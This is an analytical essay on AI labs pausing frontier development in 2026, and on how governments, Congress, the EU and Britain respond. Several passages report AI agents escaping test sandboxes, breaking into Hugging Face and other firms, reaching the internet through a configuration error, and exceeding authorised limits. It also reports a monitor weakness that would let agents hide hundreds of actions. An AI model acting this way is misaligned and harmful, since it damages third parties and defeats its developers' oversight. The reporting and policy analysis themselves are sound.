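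Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a joint version of the same idea. When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause, and other developers would pause related work too. The companies instead made separate promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The sixteen included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese start-up Zhipu. Each company set its own threshold, and nobody could penalise a company for exceeding it.

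In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling catastrophic risks, to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and remain more cautious than the other developer. This is partly reasonable, because one company's restraint prevents less harm once a similar system is on the market. But under such a clause, one careless developer can lower the standard for everybody else.

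In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of its policy made pausing depend on having a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic's condition depended on how far behind its rivals were, and no two companies can both be well ahead of each other. Unlike this condition, a promise to stop if others stop can work in a trust game, as long as each side can see what the others are doing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the condition will seldom apply to anyone.

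Promises to stop if others stop also have critics. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if all its rivals did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July. They also hacked at least one other company. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

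OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each task before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

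The break-in was one reason, and the other was OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. When the monitoring system raises a serious alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to halt the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Mia Glaese, its head of research, told reporters that OpenAI would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

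OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September another model in training found a configuration error and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

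During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of its AI agents look for ways out of its training environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated machines. Some reached the live internet, but OpenAI said none had found an easy way to do so while hiding from its monitors. The company fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of the web, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) describes as an "offline world". Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company will keep blocking internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

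Outsiders have checked only part of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

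OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to reports in late September, it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back until it could meet its safety standards. The paper also described a new procedure that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

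### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic had similar incidents, which Amodei calls less severe. He says they happened partly because the company imperfectly filtered out broken training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning. On 31 August the company announced that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

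On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January 2027, at least six weeks late. It wanted the time to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and that more than 100 others were following.

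Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones until it could detect misuse better.

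Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
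|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
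| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January at least |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Still on hold on 30 November |

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and Tech Trenches points out that outsiders won't see the new one either. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. In it, the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed. Anthropic's customers hardly noticed the delay, because the company had released two other models on 9 November.

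These pauses are evidence against the simplest view of the race, that no company will risk losing even a week. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence because its agents had broken into other firms, so it had reason to fear lawsuits and regulators as well as catastrophe. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence because no incident forced it, although protecting the weights from theft also protects its business. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Google did not slow down to match, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

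### The July letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

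The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary.

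OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. It said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help the government prepare. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi supports preparing early because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate may be unable to, or may have to use much worse methods. However, supporting preparation requires little of a company, and OpenAI's phrase "at some point in the future" doesn't commit it to anything.

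### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said on 12 September that the time had come. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

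His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

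Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their published findings but would have no other editorial control. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this step lets others watch Anthropic but does not slow it, and that everything that would slow it depended on other companies or governments. That was a fair description of the September plan, but evaluators are still a sensible place to begin because, in the pacing model, hidden progress tempts companies to cheat. The delays Anthropic announced in November partly answered the rest of the criticism.

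Amodei thinks the six-month pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense. Models then could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he says studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But more money is at stake now than in 2023, which makes a pause harder.

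In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asks Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. His other proposals include compulsory risk assessments and a power to block the training or release of models that do not meet safety standards.

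Amodei also defends Anthropic's long-standing "race to the top" strategy, in which a successful company adopts careful practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that a leading company has the most influence on others but also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example without being in first place. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify the strategy, since its rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

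### Where the other leaders stand

Altman had said in July that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. The day the September essay appeared, he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He promised to admit outside evaluators on the same terms.

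Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* says neither man endorsed the whole plan and Musk proposed no policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a version of the plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Google's releases that autumn do not prove he was insincere, because a company that favours joint limits may still compete until they are in place.

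Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main exception. In mid-September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can decide for itself when a model needs more work, which may be enough for flaws that hurt the company's own customers but is less convincing for a catastrophe that would hurt everybody.

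Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in an essay of 22 November. VOA reports that he found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He opposed a "handover" of society to AI and wrote that researchers would have to do something meaningfully different from the "default path". He called for technology that gives people more autonomy, which is an aim rather than a limit. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and went further. She wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

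### Whether pacing protects the leaders

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries, as a rule, capture the regulation meant to control them. Large companies can afford lawyers and inspectors that would bankrupt a small one, so strict rules may keep newcomers out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, thinks that if rules target a few frontier labs, those labs will get to write them and "close the club behind them". He also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

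Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. It sold shares to the public eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and the price rose about 7% on the day the essay appeared. The rise is only weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

The details of the proposal weaken the charge somewhat. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they followed the rules. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for the opposite. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, although a start-up that caught up would have to meet them too.

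Whether a limit favours the leading companies depends on how it works. If it slowed every company by the same proportion, it would preserve their ranking, which would suit the leaders. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, companies that were behind could catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Anthropic's 14-day wait is of the second kind. Le Pogam's complaint about unaccountable officials would still need an answer, such as clear legal grounds for any order and a right to appeal.

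### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The shopkeepers in a prisoner's dilemma could escape it by agreeing to close on Sundays, but competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research gives companies only partial protection.

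On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements of support for a slowdown fall short of an agreement to cut output, but companies that met in private to set a common pace would be harder to defend.

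Amodei had asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits. AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson criticized the idea, saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

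Other officials said the companies did not need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not forbid legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats.

But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 policy doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Two labs could probably tell each other legally how an agent escaped. It is much less certain that they could both promise not to train larger models until spring, as a joint pause would require.

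AI companies can slow down without an agreement between them. A lab can delay its own model, as Anthropic did, and hope that others follow. Labs might also slow down because each can see that the others are doing so, though a court might still look for a hidden deal. The safest legal route is for the government to set the limit, since competitors who obey the same law have not conspired. Between September and November, Amodei went from proposing a waiver for the companies to proposing rules that Congress would write.

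### Developers who will not follow

Many critics expect Chinese labs to use any American slowdown to catch up. Amodei takes this seriously and wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect American models from theft, and stop rivals from training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation. The New Indian Express article sees a contradiction in asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It argues that if the side that is behind will race whatever happens, it will stop only when it too fears a catastrophe, and a chip shortage won't create that fear.

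The figures support Amodei's position when delays are small. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead if Chinese labs kept their usual speed. Waiting 60 to 90 days before each new generation would soon use up all of it, unless Chinese progress slowed too. Chinese progress might slow to the extent that Chinese labs learn from American models, but stopping distillation would make them less dependent on those models.

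Open-weight models pose another problem, because anyone can download and keep improving them. Shortly before the July letter, supporters of these models published their own letter, in which they praised a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it, though Amodei said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

Supporters of pacing can reply that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most capable closed models. Slowing the development of those models would give other companies and governments more time to fix their software before an open model with the same abilities arrived. But this would help only if the delay were long enough to matter and open-weight developers were already behind. By signing the Seoul pledge, Zhipu showed that a Chinese company is willing to promise restraint, but without inspectors its promise is as hard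 to trust as any other company's.

Other critics think the companies are slowing down far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, and says Anthropic is offering to drive at 85. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models might be enough to reach extreme capability. Under Anthropic's own rule, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the time that its chief executive, Amodei, is asking for. Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that he says safety research needs.

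## How governments have answered warnings of catastrophe

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked governments for common limits. Governments had been discussing the danger together since 2023. They initially acknowledged in writing that AI could cause a catastrophe, but later mostly stopped mentioning this risk. The European Union has passed a law that covers such risks, while the American and British governments still rely on the companies' cooperation.

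### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British prime minister Rishi Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there, as did the EU. They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. One of the causes they gave was "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control. They promised to study the risks together but did not commit to any limits.

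At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers were more specific. They described models that might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also agreed to propose thresholds for severe risk before the following summit. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement, for reasons that remain unclear.

The thresholds never appeared. France hosted the February 2025 summit in Paris and changed its theme to AI as a public and economic good. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that did not mention catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained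 that the text was too vague about global governance and contained too little on national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the British government denied.

| Summit | Who signed | Wording on catastrophe | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No major AI power |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | "Severe risks", including models that evade oversight | China |
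| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | None | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | None | No major AI power |

The United States, Britain and China all signed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026 that was mostly about access to AI and economic development. It recommended voluntary measures led by industry. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but he could sign the declaration because it didn't include any.

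More governments signed as the commitments in the texts became weaker. Declining interest in safety is at most part of the explanation, because many of the later signatories have no frontier lab and worry more about missing out on AI than about superintelligence. Still, models became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, while the countries that build them went from a joint warning of catastrophe to a text with no such warning.

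### The White House Accord

In September 2026, days after Amodei called for slower development, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) treats the post as a dismissal of international guardrails. But on 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

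1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

The one-page accord cannot be enforced in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

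Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a method of testing. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended, even if those controls are too weak. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which work must stop. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul pledge of 2024, in which companies promised to set such a level for themselves.

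The accord deals directly with the summer's accidents, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. The signatories also left open whether their measures would later become law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials and the six companies agreed on some deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January too. The main penalty for missing a deadline will be embarrassment.

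### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the force would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

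The Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memorandum covers foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, as well as protecting American leadership. It also requests advice on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can charge a person who uses an AI agent to rob a bank, but the memorandum is much less useful for dealing with an agent that breaks into a company without being told to.

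The American body that tests frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

In 2026 the administration used its power over the labs to decide who could access new models, but it hasn't used that power to slow the models' development.

### Congress before and after the midterms

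On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Companies would also have to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements. The government could break up companies that disobeyed and imprison their executives for decades.

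The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities meet this definition. Trump writes that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", but his administration uses that term for all AI, so he is not necessarily endorsing what Sanders wants to ban.

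Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that the party's first task should be to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and Casar agreed, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and said he would reintroduce his bill in January. A new group, Irreplaceable, has begun a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt all frontier development. It is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

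So far the election has changed expectations more than law. The old Congress, which mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, sits until January (AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026)). After that, Democrats will run the committees and could subpoena companies for documents about their accidents. House Democrats have already asked five frontier labs to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of discovering them, but the labs can still refuse.

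Passing a law will be harder. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) lists the obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them until January 2029. Democrats also disagree about whether AI companies should need a licence or a charter like a bank's, or simply face more liability for harm. Senator Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, but her six principles do not include a pause.

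Some Republicans would support limits. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed making AI developers liable for harm, and the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have supporters in both parties. Requiring companies to be able to switch off their own systems is much easier to defend in a Republican district than banning them from building better ones. A compulsory pause before 2029 would need either Trump's consent or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and neither looks likely without a much worse accident than those of 2026.

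### What Brussels can order

The EU's AI Act is the main exception to voluntary rules. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, meaning models that can do many different tasks. A model counts as a possible "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a level that all the leading models exceed. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The lawmakers repeated, almost word for word, the Bletchley summit declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control".

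In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, which covers loss of control as one of four main risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the law, but it still has to obey the Act.

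These powers are only a few months old and have a large gap, because the Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market. OpenAI's accident of 20 September involved a model that was still in training, in a country where the Commission has no authority. Companies that signed the code have promised to assess risks during development too, but the Commission can't stop a training run in Texas. It can only keep the finished model out of Europe, which would make it less profitable.

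### Britain has the experts but no law

The Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won that year's election but has not yet introduced a bill. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A few weeks later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

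Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the most respected government body of its kind, tests frontier models but is not a regulator. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an accident. The committee found ten gaps in British safeguards. It wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a separate regulator that could pause risky training and block releases (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

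Burnham's language changed sharply on 30 November, when he told MPs that the world was near a "tipping point" at which AI might improve itself with little or no human involvement. He was relying on a letter from the institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also said it had "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

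Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" that November. He proposed four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026): people must be able to see when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and accidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and the public must benefit. The government has put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

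None of this would slow a frontier lab, and the announcement did not include a frontier AI bill. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the summit to act. He could start in Britain, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### Two chief executives at the Security Council

Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar presented their bill. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives urged the UN to act. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, had asked governments to learn how to test AI systems when he spoke at the council's first meeting on AI in July 2023.

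The briefing brought the two companies' warnings to the Security Council but gave nobody the power to act on them. The council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them, as the United States and the Soviet Union could in 1946. American support even for studying the subject is doubtful. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

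### Governments and labs side by side

On 30 November, the day of Burnham's warning, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes them as adding that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. This demand is stronger than anything in Burnham's four principles or Trump's accord.

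| | On loss of control | Rules it has accepted or made | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administration | Trump rejects guardrails, but the accord covers models that hack | A voluntary accord | Created the Super Intelligence Force and controlled access to some models |
| European Union | Treats it as a systemic risk | The AI Act, with fines and withdrawals | Began enforcement in August 2026 |
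| Britain | Burnham sees a "tipping point" | No frontier AI law | Tests models and seeks a G20 compact |
| China | Signed the Bletchley warning | Security assessments for public chatbots | Has enforced them since 2023 |
| OpenAI | Wants limits that rise with safeguards | Its own framework, the accord and EU law | Paused some training twice and held back a model |
| Anthropic | Amodei wants development to slow | Its own policy, the accord and EU law | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |
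| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis supports a form of pacing | Its own thresholds, the accord and EU law | Kept releasing models |
| Meta | Alexandr Wang doubts people could control a superintelligence | The accord and EU law | Delayed one model |

Two labs have stopped some of their own work, but no government is publicly known to have ordered a lab to stop training a model for fear of losing control of it. The EU can, however, compel companies to follow the AI Act, whereas a company can quickly drop its own promises, as Anthropic did with its original promise to pause.

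### Do governments know too little?

The labs see their newest models months before anyone else and know about accidents that they may never report. The US government's own testing body is small, so the government depends on the labs for information, much as President Truman depended on General Groves for his estimate of the Soviet atomic programme.

But ignorance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Britain's institute has tested frontier models since 2023, yet Britain has no frontier law, while the EU passed one with far less testing experience. Information seems to affect when leaders speak more than whether they legislate. Burnham spoke out after reading the institute's letter and talking to Amodei and Hassabis, and a few days after a cyberattack, apparently carried out with the help of AI, disrupted Britain's work and pensions ministry.

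### Do voters object to limits?

American voters want more caution on AI. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. In an NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Sanders told the Senate that 81% of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, and that 46 of the 47 communities that voted on new data centres chose to stop or limit them (Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). Sanders chose these figures to support his bill, but they are consistent with the independent polls.

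The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it counted a voter who was angry about electricity prices the same as one who feared superintelligence. These numbers therefore don't show that people voted on the risk of extinction. Congress also can't infer from a wish for slower development whether to pass an audit rule or a ban. The Americans who wanted a nuclear test ban in the 1950s knew what they wanted the government to stop. Opinion on AI is less definite, which leaves politicians free to answer it with a hearing or a limit on data centres.

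### Do the warnings serve the labs?

Some American officials suspected a commercial motive when the companies asked for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's statement of 30 November also has an obvious commercial use, since Altman and Brockman want shared standards to keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

The industry's political spending is another reason for suspicion. In 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws and favors lighter national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A government that hears opposing messages from one industry can easily choose the one it prefers.

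Self-interest doesn't make the warning false, though, and the British institute has no model to sell. It isn't fully independent of the labs, because it depends on them for access, but its letter focused more on the weakness of their safety methods than on the power of their products. Suspicion of the labs is a good reason to keep them from writing the rules, but not to go without rules, because a company that exaggerates danger to impress investors should find compulsory inspection unwelcome.

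### Who would pay for slowing down?

Economic cost fits the pattern best. The United States has most of the leading labs, and Trump sees them as essential to competition with China and to the stock market. Every country would share any safety gained from an American slowdown, but Americans would bear most of the economic loss. The EU has only one well-known developer of large models, the French company Mistral, so its rules fall mainly on foreign companies. Britain is in between. The Commons committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and hopes that AI testing will become an export industry.

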